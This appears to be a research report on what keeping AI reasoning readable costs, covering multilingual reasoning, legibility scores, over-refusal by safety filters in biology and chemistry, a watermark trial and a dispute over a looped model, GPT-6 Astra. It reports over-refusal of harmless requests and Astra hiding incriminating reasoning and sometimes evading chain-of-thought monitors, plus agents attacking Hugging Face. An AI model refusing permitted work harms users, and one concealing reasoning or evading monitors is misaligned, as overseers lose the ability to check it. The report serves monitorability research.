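Training on correct answers tends to shift a model's reasoning toward the language that dominated its earlier training. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) documents this shift during reinforcement learning. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to reason in the user's language partly through a reward for consistency. When the researchers removed that reward, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English.

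The loss can be large. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on Korean questions with reasoning in English, in Korean, or in English with key terms and quotations left in Korean.

| Language of the reasoning | Math, Gemma-3-4B | Math, Kanana-1.5-8B | Korean language and culture, Gemma-3-4B | Korean language and culture, Kanana-1.5-8B |
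|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.1% | 60.5% | 50.3% | 66.2% |
| Korean | 25.6% | 31.8% | 40.6% | 67.2% |
| Mixed | 55.8% | 57.4% | 54.9% | 74.6% |

Reasoning in Korean roughly halved the mathematics scores compared with reasoning in English. On questions about Korean language and culture, it lowered Gemma's score by 10 points but did not lower Kanana's. The mixture scored best in three of the four columns, perhaps because a model that reasons only in English can mistranslate a question and then stray from its original wording. Each figure comes from a single evaluation, so the smaller differences may be noise.

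A newer experiment found much smaller losses outside difficult mathematics. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, trained two versions of a 3.35-billion-parameter model from Cohere. The training data differed only in the language of the reasoning, which was English for one version and a mix of 45 languages for the other. The scores below are averages over prompts in languages other than English.

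| Task | Trained to reason in English | Trained to reason in the user's language |
|---|---|---|
| Harder mathematics (PolyMath) | 18.6% | 11.1% |
| Open-ended writing, judged by GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 85.8% |
| Following instructions | 52.8% | 50.7% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 72.3% | 70.7% |
| Questions about local culture | 42.6% | 39.8% |

On a sixth task, grade-school mathematics, the loss was also no more than about 3 points. In return, the second model reasoned in the user's language at least 93% of the time on every task, while the first almost never did so in mathematics. Mofakhami and colleagues describe the loss as minimal, which is fair for most of the results, but the second model solved 40% fewer of the harder mathematics problems than it otherwise would have. It learned from machine-translated reasoning in the non-English languages, so translation errors may account for some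 of that loss.

Developers can also try to change the language a model reasons in without further training. When asked to think in the language of the prompt, Qwen3.5-4B complied only 0.2% of the time on PolyMath. Forcing the language by starting the model's reasoning with a phrase in it raised compliance to 88% but lowered accuracy from 40% to 28%. The same method lowered open-ended writing scores by 12 points and raised instruction-following scores by 10. Mofakhami and colleagues conclude that forcing is no substitute for training. The writing scores support this conclusion, but on PolyMath the forced model lost a smaller share of its correct answers (31%) than the trained one.

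### How researchers score legibility

All these experiments measure what models lose when their reasoning is kept readable, but their definitions of "readable" differ. The most detailed scale comes from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, in which researchers at Google DeepMind asked a language model to grade reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and, separately, for coverage.

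| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Easy to follow, all in the prompt's language | Every step needed to reach the answer |
| 3 | Mostly clear, with a few obscure phrases | Most of the steps |
| 2 | Some parts make no sense, or languages mix | Some steps, with several important ones missing |
| 1 | Mostly unintelligible, or mostly in another language | Only a few of the steps |
| 0 | Gibberish, or entirely in another language | None of the steps |

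Suppose the question is to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. Reasoning that consists only of "I must compute √25 = 5" gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage. A complete derivation in German, when the question is in English, gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

The language rule is written as if the reader were the person who wrote the prompt, so English reasoning about a Hindi puzzle scores 0 even if every auditor at the company reads English. The DeepMind researchers chose this strict rule because a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language, and they say a later version could accept any widely used language.

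Five reasoning models were graded on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle benchmarks. Converted to percentages, their scores ranged from 97% to nearly 100% for legibility and from 95% to 99% for coverage. Scores this high can reveal a sharp decline but leave little room to measure an improvement. They also depend somewhat on the grader. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered Qwen3 235B's legibility score from 97% to 94%, a larger difference than most of those between models.

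The scores also omit much that an overseer might want to know. They cover only problems the model solved, because scoring confused reasoning on failed problems would mix legibility with ability. But in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, legibility fell most on questions the model couldn't reliably solve. Reasoning that contradicts the final answer can still get full marks if it also contains the steps needed to reach that answer. The scores don't measure whether the model used the reasoning it wrote or whether it was trying to deceive the grader. The researchers advise against training on the scores, since a model could learn to raise them without becoming easier to monitor.

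A capable grader may also overestimate how legible reasoning is to a weaker overseer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning can look coherent line by line and still skip steps that only a strong model could fill in, and a weaker overseer would get stuck there. Kirchner and colleagues test whether a person or small model can tell right solutions from wrong ones. This is closer to what a weaker overseer needs, but it takes more work.

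### Monitorability as a side effect of training

So far, developers have given something up for legibility, but it can also come as a side effect of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and nobody rewards the model for being easy to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju tested this on models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026). In most of their tests, they put hints into the questions and had another model, the monitor, judge from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 70% and clears 90% scores 0.63.

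Scores often rose quickly in the first 300 training steps. Training on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and instruction-following tasks raised them by 0.15 in that period and by another 0.09 over the next 500 steps. With mathematics alone, they rose by 0.11 and then fell by 0.04.

Xiong and colleagues found that whether training made a model's reasoning easier to monitor depended heavily on the training data. Training the larger model on science made its reasoning slightly harder to monitor on science questions and much harder on code. Instruction-following tasks helped most, even when they came after the other training, but training on those tasks alone substantially reduced the smaller model's performance.

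The smaller model's average score was 0.21 when it was trained on hard problems, compared with 0.39 when it was trained on easy ones. Raising the response limit during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, which allowed longer reasoning, lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29 but slightly improved performance on the tasks. A developer who kept the shorter limit for the sake of oversight would give up that small improvement.

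The higher scores may also overstate what a monitor can learn. As scores rose, the models' attention (the weight the network gives to earlier text) shifted toward the question. When the models wrote the answer, it also shifted away from the reasoning. The hints were in the question, so a model could score better by following the question more closely, without relying more on its written reasoning. Xiong and colleagues checked this by altering the end of the reasoning to see whether the answer changed with it. The results mostly agreed with the original scores for the larger model, but agreement varied by subject for the smaller one.

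### What the legibility tax depends on

Much of the variation makes sense if the tax depends on how far a requirement moves a model from the way it would otherwise reason. QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in only 0.6% of its responses to English problems, so an English-only rule would almost never affect it. Reasoning in Korean is a much bigger change for a model that learned to reason mostly in English, and the tax is far larger. A requirement can improve performance when the model's default way of reasoning works poorly, as with the Hindi puzzles and the Chinese exam problems.

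Model size also matters, but not in a simple way. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) compared ways of training Qwen2.5 models on multilingual mathematics. Fixing the language of every practice response significantly hurt the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Leaving the language free in every response improved the 3-billion-parameter model's English score by 2.4%, but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's performance by 7.6%, compared with a mixture of fixed and free responses. These effects are too inconsistent among small models to predict what would happen in a frontier model.

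If a model already reasons in English and its overseer reads English, the performance lost by keeping its reasoning legible is probably close to zero today. The loss could grow if longer training on correct answers alone makes reasoning harder to follow, as it did when Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only for correctness. None of these experiments measured how much performance is lost by ruling out recurrent depth.

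## Measurements on live systems

Researchers chose the questions in all the experiments on watermarks, formats and legible reasoning. A company that serves the public can instead test a restriction on real requests, in the proportions people send them. The larger number of requests also helps measure rare events. If a filter blocks one harmless request in 2,000, a benchmark of 500 questions will most likely contain no blocks. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 2,000 takes about 6,000 independent requests without a block.

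*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested a program that screens plans for editing the human genome. The program refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which is consistent with a true false-refusal rate of up to 1.03%. But the plans came from only three templates, and if each template counts as one independent test, the upper bound rises to 63.2%.

Live traffic has different weaknesses. Its requests aren't labeled harmful or harmless, so a company can count the ones it blocks but must find out separately which were harmless. Everyday requests dominate the average, which can hide problems that specialists have. And users who give up on a model after a few refusals stop appearing in its traffic.

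### Anthropic's filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) describes a pair of filters for Anthropic's Claude models. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. The published figures are for a version that blocks information about chemical weapons. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refused conversations.

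Anthropic noted that this rise was not statistically significant, which is correct if the two refusal rates come from separate samples. But both rates seem to describe the same conversations. If they do, the 19 extra refusals are not a chance difference between groups, because a filter can only add refusals. The remaining uncertainty is how well 5,000 conversations represent all the others, which puts the true increase between about 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

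The increase was also partly a choice, because Sharma and colleagues set the filters' thresholds to catch as much as possible while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points of false refusals on a public collection of longer chats. The list of forbidden subjects also affects the false-refusal rate. Filters built by the same method around a different list had a rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

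The other widely cited figure, a 23.7% increase in computation, is an estimate. Sharma and colleagues calculated it by multiplying the lengths of 1,000 real exchanges by Anthropic's published prices for each model. The average request, including everything earlier in the conversation, was 19,323 tokens long, and the average answer was 607. Requests therefore made up about 97% of the text the classifiers had to process. By this estimate, the output filter accounts for less than 1 of the 23.7 percentage points.

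A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a successor that judges each answer together with the request. For a month from December 2025, they ran it as a "shadow deployment" on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring real requests without affecting what users received. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, 87% below the original system's. The paper's figure also includes harmful queries, so the rate for harmless ones should be no higher.

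The 87% overstates the improvement from the new design. Cunningham and colleagues also built a newer version of the old two-classifier system, which refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The new system's rate is about a third lower than that. The original 0.38% was also a share of conversations, which can contain many queries, and it came from a filter with a different list of subjects.

| System | Refusals per million | Computation used by the filter (rebuilt older design = 100) |
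|---|---|---|
| Original filters, January 2025 | 3,800 (conversations) | not compared |
| Older design, rebuilt | 730 | 100 |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 380 | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 360 | 27.8 |
| Final system | 500 | 3.5 |

The final system refused more queries than either of the two versions before it. If their traffic was comparable, Anthropic accepted about 140 more refusals per million queries than with two classifiers in sequence, and cut the filter's computation to an eighth.

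Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% overhead if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%. However, the filter actually monitored Sonnet 4.5, which was cheaper to run than Opus 4, so the same filter would add a larger percentage to its cost.

### How the computing cost fell

Most of the saving in compute came from no longer running an accurate classifier on every exchange. Suppose that classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier about a third of its size in front of it and passed on only the 10% of exchanges that looked suspicious. Average compute fell to 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43 units per exchange. The small classifier could be overcautious because flagging a harmless exchange led to a second check rather than a refusal.

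Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses internal numbers that the model already calculates for each token as it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, this would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe therefore adds almost no compute, and it passed only 5.5% of the traffic to the accurate classifier. That reduced the total compute from 0.43 units to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction they report. Newer models and more efficient software had already cut the compute for the accurate classifier itself to about a third.

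Other companies can apparently monitor models with similar overhead. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) also reads the internal states of the model it monitors. On a test server running a model with 122 billion parameters, it added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the total response time, depending on how much of the earlier text it took into account.

### Where the refusals fall

A refusal rate that averages 0.05% can be much higher for a few users. If all the refusals fell in one field that made up 1% of requests, people in that field would have one request in 20 refused.

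Sharma and colleagues found this kind of concentration in chemistry. Their filters wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, which are mostly at school or college level, but 26.05% of those in the graduate-level GPQA. They also tested 1,000 real chemistry conversations between people and chatbots. The model refused 3.6%, and the filters blocked another 3.4%, about nine times what they added on general traffic. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes for the same level of protection, so Sharma and colleagues expect the problem to shrink.

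The probe takes less compute than separate classifiers, but it may lead to more restrictions on harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In the final system, a second classifier reviews those flags, but the probe's score still makes up just over half of the verdict.

Two benchmarks from 2026 measured refusals in biology. One of them, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), put 144 harmless questions to 52 models, ten times each. Most models answered more than 98% of them. The lowest scores were 76.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 78.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. Their refusals clustered in subjects such as general virology, biosafety and the history of bioweapons, which Marshall and colleagues had deliberately chosen because they are close to dangerous subjects. A biologist with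 a more typical mix of questions would probably meet fewer refusals.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models for help designing proteins. Each set of three prompts applied the same task to a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one from a tightly regulated organism or toxin. The harmless versions still drew many refusals.

| Model | Harmless biology questions refused (BioTIER) | Harmless protein-design requests refused (RefusalBench) |
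|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 2% or less | 58% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2% to 5% | 3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 2% or less | 92% |

The type of request explains some of the difference. BioTIER's harmless questions are mostly short and conceptual, while RefusalBench asks for working procedures. The Claude models' refusal rate for harmless prompts in RefusalBench ranged from 10% for predicting a protein's structure to 84% for designing an enzyme. The rate was 100% for making a protein more stable, but that figure comes from only three prompts.

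Kimi K2.6 answered nearly all the harmless questions and most of the dangerous ones in BioTIER, but it refused almost everything in RefusalBench. The two research teams may have used the model through different services, or their graders may have treated empty or unfinished answers differently. Either way, one benchmark's refusal rate is weak evidence of how often the model will refuse a particular user.

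A model can also refuse more harmless requests without becoming much more cautious about dangerous ones. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the refusal rate on RefusalBench's harmless prompts rose from 33% to 77%. Both versions refused every prompt in the highest-risk group, and the refusal rate in the middle group rose only from 92% to 96%.

Weidener and colleagues also point out that in an automated research workflow, a refusal at any step can stop the whole project. At Anthropic's average of 0.05% per request, a project with 100 independent requests would have about a 5% chance of being blocked at least once. In practice, refusals depend on the subject, so most projects would never encounter one, while a few in fields where refusals are common might stop almost immediately.

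### Separating the filter from the model

A user who receives a refusal often can't tell whether it came from the model or from a filter. The difference matters to developers because retraining the model won't fix an oversensitive filter. RefusalBench measures both kinds of refusal together, so the percentages above don't show the effect of output filters alone.

Results from RefusalBench suggest that some of Claude's refusals may come from a separate filter. Almost all of the Claude models' refusals (99.8%) had the same stated reason, a safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues consider more consistent with a few standard refusal messages than with case-by-case reasoning. When they varied the general instructions that precede each conversation, the refusal rates of the two Claude models they tested changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three models from other companies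 changed by 27 to 87 points. A separate filter would probably react less to such instructions than a model would. These results don't show how many of the harmless requests the model would have answered without the filter.

Marshall and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in spring 2026 and again on July 2. The share of dangerous requests refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. The service around the model issued none of the refusals in the spring and nearly all of them in July. The share of the 144 harmless questions answered changed by at most about 2 percentage points. Google seems to have added or tightened a filter that had little effect on harmless questions, at least the ones tested.

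Someone who runs both the guardrail and the model can tell exactly which refusals come from each. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, studied guardrails that check a request before the model sees it. When a guardrail blocks a request, a fixed message replaces the model's answer, so counting those messages gives the number of guardrail refusals, and the remaining refusals come from the model. On harmful requests, a guardrail called WildGuard produced 0%, 41% to 45%, or 99% of the refusals, depending on the text it received. It produced 0% when none of the request reached it, and 99% when the researchers gave it a clearer version than a real filter would get.

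These shares separate refusals issued by the filter from those issued by the model, but they don't measure how many refusals would disappear if the developer removed the filter, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. Sharma and colleagues' chemistry test avoids this problem by counting only blocks on requests that the model had answered. In that test, the filters caused 3.4 of the 7.0 points of refusals, or just under half.

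### Hard test sets and ordinary requests

Zhang and colleagues also tested two guardrails on two sets of harmless prompts, one chosen for looking dangerous and the other more ordinary. The paper reports the gap between the harmful and harmless requests blocked, which can be used to calculate the false-refusal rates.

| Guardrail | Harmful requests blocked | Hard harmless prompts blocked | Ordinary harmless prompts blocked |
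|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100% | 78% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 10% | 1% |

The false refusal rate was six times as high on the hard set as on the ordinary set for WildGuard, and about ten times as high for Llama Guard. Each set had only 100 prompts, so Llama Guard's 1% rate on the ordinary set represents a single refusal. Even the ordinary prompts come from a benchmark designed to provoke false refusals, so the rates on real traffic are probably lower.

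Hard sets are useful for comparing filters because a filter that rarely makes mistakes on ordinary requests produces too few errors on them to analyze. Predicting how many users will complain also requires knowing how often people send requests like those in the hard set. If such requests made up 1 in 1,000 and the rest were like the ordinary set, WildGuard's overall false-refusal rate would be about 13.1%, almost entirely from the ordinary requests. A filter that had the same 78% false-refusal rate on the hard set but never blocked ordinary requests would have an overall rate of 0.08%.

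### Google's watermark trial

Dathathri, See and colleagues published the best-known live measurement of a watermark in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (*Nature*, October 2024). Google randomly routed some Gemini requests to a version of the chatbot with the SynthID-Text watermark and the rest to the normal version. The researchers compared how often users clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant.

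Random assignment makes this a strong test of whether users noticed a general drop in quality. Suppose each version wrote 10 million responses and users gave a thumbs up to 1% of them. Each version would receive about 100,000, and the two totals would typically differ by about 450 by chance. If the watermark made answers generally worse and reduced thumbs up by 2%, the watermarked version's total would fall by 2,000, which would be obvious.

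Damage to a small group of requests could easily escape notice. Suppose 2% of the requests were mathematics problems and the watermark spoiled 5% of those answers, producing 10,000 wrong answers. If users would have given a thumbs up to only 1% of them, the number of thumbs-up ratings would fall by 100, too little to distinguish from chance. The thumbs-down rate would reveal the errors only if enough users recognized and reported them. A user who asks for a fact usually doesn't know the answer, and watermarks in laboratory tests sometimes lowered accuracy while leaving the prose fluent.

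The trial also used a distortion-free setting of SynthID-Text, so it provides no evidence that a green list would be equally harmless. Google has since replaced the Gemini models used in the trial with newer ones, some of which reason at length before answering. No company seems to have published a comparable live trial of a watermark on a reasoning model.

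## The case of GPT-6 Astra and unwritten reasoning

Developers can't use live traffic to measure what a model loses when they avoid a design to keep its reasoning readable. The most public dispute about that loss concerns recurrent depth, which OpenAI reportedly used in GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, it disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

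### How recurrent depth works

An ordinary transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list once through a stack of blocks, or layers, each with its own weights. It then scores the possible next tokens. A network with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends the list through some or all of the blocks again before scoring. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July 2026. It runs the list through its 22 blocks, then runs the output through the same blocks again, so it performs 44 steps per token with the weights of 22 blocks.

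The extra steps leave no text because the network doesn't produce a token between the two passes. An ordinary transformer doesn't produce one between blocks either, and a conventional model with 44 different blocks would do just as much unwritten computation. The important measure for oversight is depth, the number of steps in a row the network can take before it has to produce a token.

An ordinary transformer can't get around this limit by passing unwritten results from one token to the next. While processing a new token, a block can use what lower blocks calculated for earlier tokens, but not what higher blocks did. A chain of steps can therefore only move upward, and once it reaches the top it can continue only through a written token. For a problem that takes 10,000 steps in a row, a network 100 blocks deep has to write about 100 tokens along the way, and a network 200 blocks deep about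 50.

A looped model can still write a chain of thought, and on long problems it has to. Raschka points out that looping only adds computation before each token, and that Astra still produces reasoning text. Kahn (2026), in a *Fortune* article about safety experts' objections to Astra's design, describes the final answer as a looped model's only readable output, which is not true of looped models in general.

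Other designs do let a model reason without writing out each step. Raschka describes the "full-bandwidth transformer" of August 2026, which feeds the network's final internal state for one token into its processing of the next, so a chain of steps can continue without passing through text. In a 1-billion-parameter model, this shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy, but the reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that no developer had confirmed using this kind of latent reasoning in a frontier model.

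Looping could still take a model some way in that direction, because whoever runs it can sometimes choose the number of passes. A 2025 research model called Huginn has two initial blocks, four looped blocks and two final ones, so with 64 loops it performs 260 steps per token. Its score on HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations, stopped improving after about eight loops, but its mathematics and programming improved with more. *Parcae* (2026) also found that the benefit of extra loops levels off predictably across model sizes. In another experiment that Raschka describes, looping barely changed how much a model could memorize but improved its answers to multi-step math problems. Looping therefore mainly improves reasoning, which is what an overseer would most like to see written out.

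### What recurrent depth saves

Kahn writes that studies have shown looped transformers matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but doesn't name the studies. Researchers have found reductions of that size from looping, but in stored weights rather than computing power. The figures below compare three looped models with conventional models of the same depth, counting only the weights in the blocks.

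| Model | Blocks stored | Steps per token | Weights saved | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 44 | 50% | about none |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 192 | 75% | about none |
| Huginn with 32 loops | 8 | 132 | 94% | about none |

Reusing a block takes as much computation as using it the first time. Looping doesn't shrink the cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens either, because the second pass produces different results from the first. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the passes, which halved its size but made the model worse.

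*SMELT* (2026), a study from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, notes that earlier looped models matched unlooped models several times their size on some reasoning tasks. A model that matches another two to ten times its size has 50% to 90% fewer weights, so Kahn's figure may be a saving in memory mistaken for a saving in computation. Saving memory also matters, since a smaller model needs fewer or cheaper processors to hold it, but a developer who passed up looping would not be using two to ten times as much computation as a rival.

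To find the saving in computation, researchers have to compare models that use equal amounts of it. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) did this in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* with 116 training runs. Every model performed 20 steps per token, but some used 20 different blocks while others looped a shorter stack two, four or eight times. Looping made the models worse at predicting text. The results fitted a formula for a looped model's effective size:

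effective size = weights used once + r^0.46 × looped weights,

where r is the number of loops. With four loops, r^0.46 is about 1.9, so a looped block is worth 1.9 different blocks but takes the computation of four. In Schwethelm and colleagues' example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million, but training it takes as much computation as training an ordinary model with 1 billion. By this measure, looping increases the computation needed by about 70%.

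*Truncate or Not?* (2026) reports better results for looping. It found that two fully trained loops were equivalent to nearly two different blocks, compared with about 1.4 under Schwethelm and colleagues' formula. Its looped models nearly matched the best ordinary models for the same computation and had substantially fewer weights, so even here looping saved only memory.

*SMELT* did find a saving in computation. It argued that Schwethelm and colleagues' looped models may have done worse because they had fewer weights, not because looping is inefficient. The study used mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many interchangeable parts, called experts, so a designer can add weights without adding much computation. In one pair, the ordinary model had 12 layers with 192 experts each. The looped version ran the middle six layers twice, with every layer narrowed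 to offset the extra computation and the number of experts raised to 288 to restore the lost weights. The two models had about the same computation per token, total weights and cache size.

With these matched designs, looping reduced the training computation needed for a given prediction accuracy by 6.8% to 18.0%. By Leike's conversion, a developer who refused to loop would need about 7% to 22% more computation to reach the same accuracy. The benefit may be larger for reasoning. *SMELT* found that benchmark scores improved more than the gains in prediction would suggest, and that prediction improved most on code. It also cites an earlier comparison at equal computation in which looped models predicted text less well but did disproportionately well on reasoning.

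Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether these savings apply to Astra. The largest *SMELT* models stored 54 billion parameters but used about 1.6 billion for each token, and they trained on up to 215 billion tokens, which takes roughly 2 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Raschka cites a statement by Nvidia's chief executive that Astra trained on about 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors. If each did 10¹⁵ useful operations per second for a month, the total would be about 2.6 × 10²⁶, more than 100,000 times as much. Looping's advantage grew with computation across the range that *SMELT* tested, so it could be larger for Astra, but this estimate is far outside that range. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) fits a law that also lets the number of loops vary, which might help a developer plan a larger model but doesn't replace a test at that size.

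### From the position paper to Astra's release

People on both sides of the dispute had already agreed in writing that readable reasoning was worth protecting. In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organizations published the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They included Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

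The paper describes readable reasoning as a useful but fragile opportunity for oversight, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the paper called for standard tests of monitorability, published results, and training and deployment decisions that weigh monitorability alongside capability. OpenAI did some of this. It introduced a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, and in April 2026 Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data and some of the code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

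On September 1, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique which had improved Astra's performance would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, adds that the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, who identified the technique as recurrent depth. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read.)

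Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was right, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the choice "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied heavily on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

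Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If a leading company traded some readability for performance and suffered no consequences, its rivals might copy the technique and take it further. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications. Hashim describes a stricter view, that no company should sacrifice even a little monitorability for performance, because the rule against it is easier to defend if nobody has broken it.

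The position paper doesn't contain that rule. It recommends that developers weigh monitorability against other aims, so a company could decide that a small loss is acceptable. Whether OpenAI followed the paper depends on whether it compared the loss with the gain before choosing the architecture, and it has not published such a comparison.

Pachocki replied on September 2 that the aim was to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", its 2023 model. He agreed that monitoring the chain of thought was fragile and getting harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and said OpenAI was working on ways to strengthen it. Kahn also reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep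 the reasoning legible. But Pachocki doesn't mention looping in his posted statement, and Davies and Bearman write that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it.

OpenAI released the model and its *Safety overview* (2026) the next day. The overview states that Astra was less monitorable than Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI called preserving monitorability a "core goal" of its research and said the results showed the need to check models in ways that don't rely on the chain of thought.

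The same overview reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI takes this as evidence of better alignment, and it may well be. But if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, a model that wrote down less of its incriminating reasoning would also receive fewer of them. Losing monitorability therefore makes other safety results harder to interpret, a problem that comparisons of computing bills don't capture.

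### Testing OpenAI's reply

Pachocki's figure for depth is partly reassuring. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, it can't carry out an arbitrarily long calculation between two tokens, so it still has to write something down on problems that need many steps in a row.

The figure shows little else. Looping a whole stack twice would double the depth, and looping only the middle half twice would raise it by 50%, but Raschka notes that a company could also double the depth with ordinary blocks. OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't check the ratio. The ratio also uses a 2023 model as its baseline, while the reported fall in monitorability is relative to Sol, so the change in depth between Sol and Astra would be more informative.

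Depth also limits how many steps a model can take, but it doesn't determine how much the model achieves in each one. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, a detailed safety report quoted by Davies and Bearman, the set of tasks the model can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition math problems without writing out any reasoning. If depth has at most doubled since 2023 while unwritten reasoning has improved this much, better use of each step probably explains a good part of the improvement. That supports Pachocki's claim that other causes matter, but it also means that limiting depth is a weak safeguard.

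OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on November 10, 2026, with Pachocki among its authors, examined those causes. It used two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Its summary reports that lower perplexity (better prediction of text) before fine-tuning and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

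Pachocki was therefore right that monitorability would probably decline without any change of architecture. But the study also lists architecture as a cause, so recurrent depth could still have contributed to Astra's decline. The summary doesn't rank the causes or attribute the decline to any of them. The study also comes from the company whose decision is in question, although the conclusion is unflattering to a company that relies on this kind of monitoring.

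To predict the token after "3,847 plus 5,926 equals", a network has to work out at least the start of the sum before it writes anything. As it gets better at such predictions, it can do more in a single pass. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by draganover (December 5, 2026), compiles evidence for this and reports a strong correlation between models' perplexity and the later ability of their fine-tuned versions to work without written reasoning. The post adds that architectural changes such as looping can increase that ability further.

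A correlation across models can't show that prediction is the only cause, because models with better perplexity also tend to be newer and to differ in their later training. Data from more companies would help, and the post asks every frontier laboratory to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their "time horizon" without a chain of thought. This is the length of the tasks a model can complete without writing out its reasoning, measured by how long the tasks take people. OpenAI has already published this relationship. With data from other laboratories, researchers could check whether Astra does more unwritten reasoning than its perplexity predicts. A result well above the trend would suggest that Astra's architecture or something else particular to it plays a part, while a result on the trend would support Pachocki's explanation.

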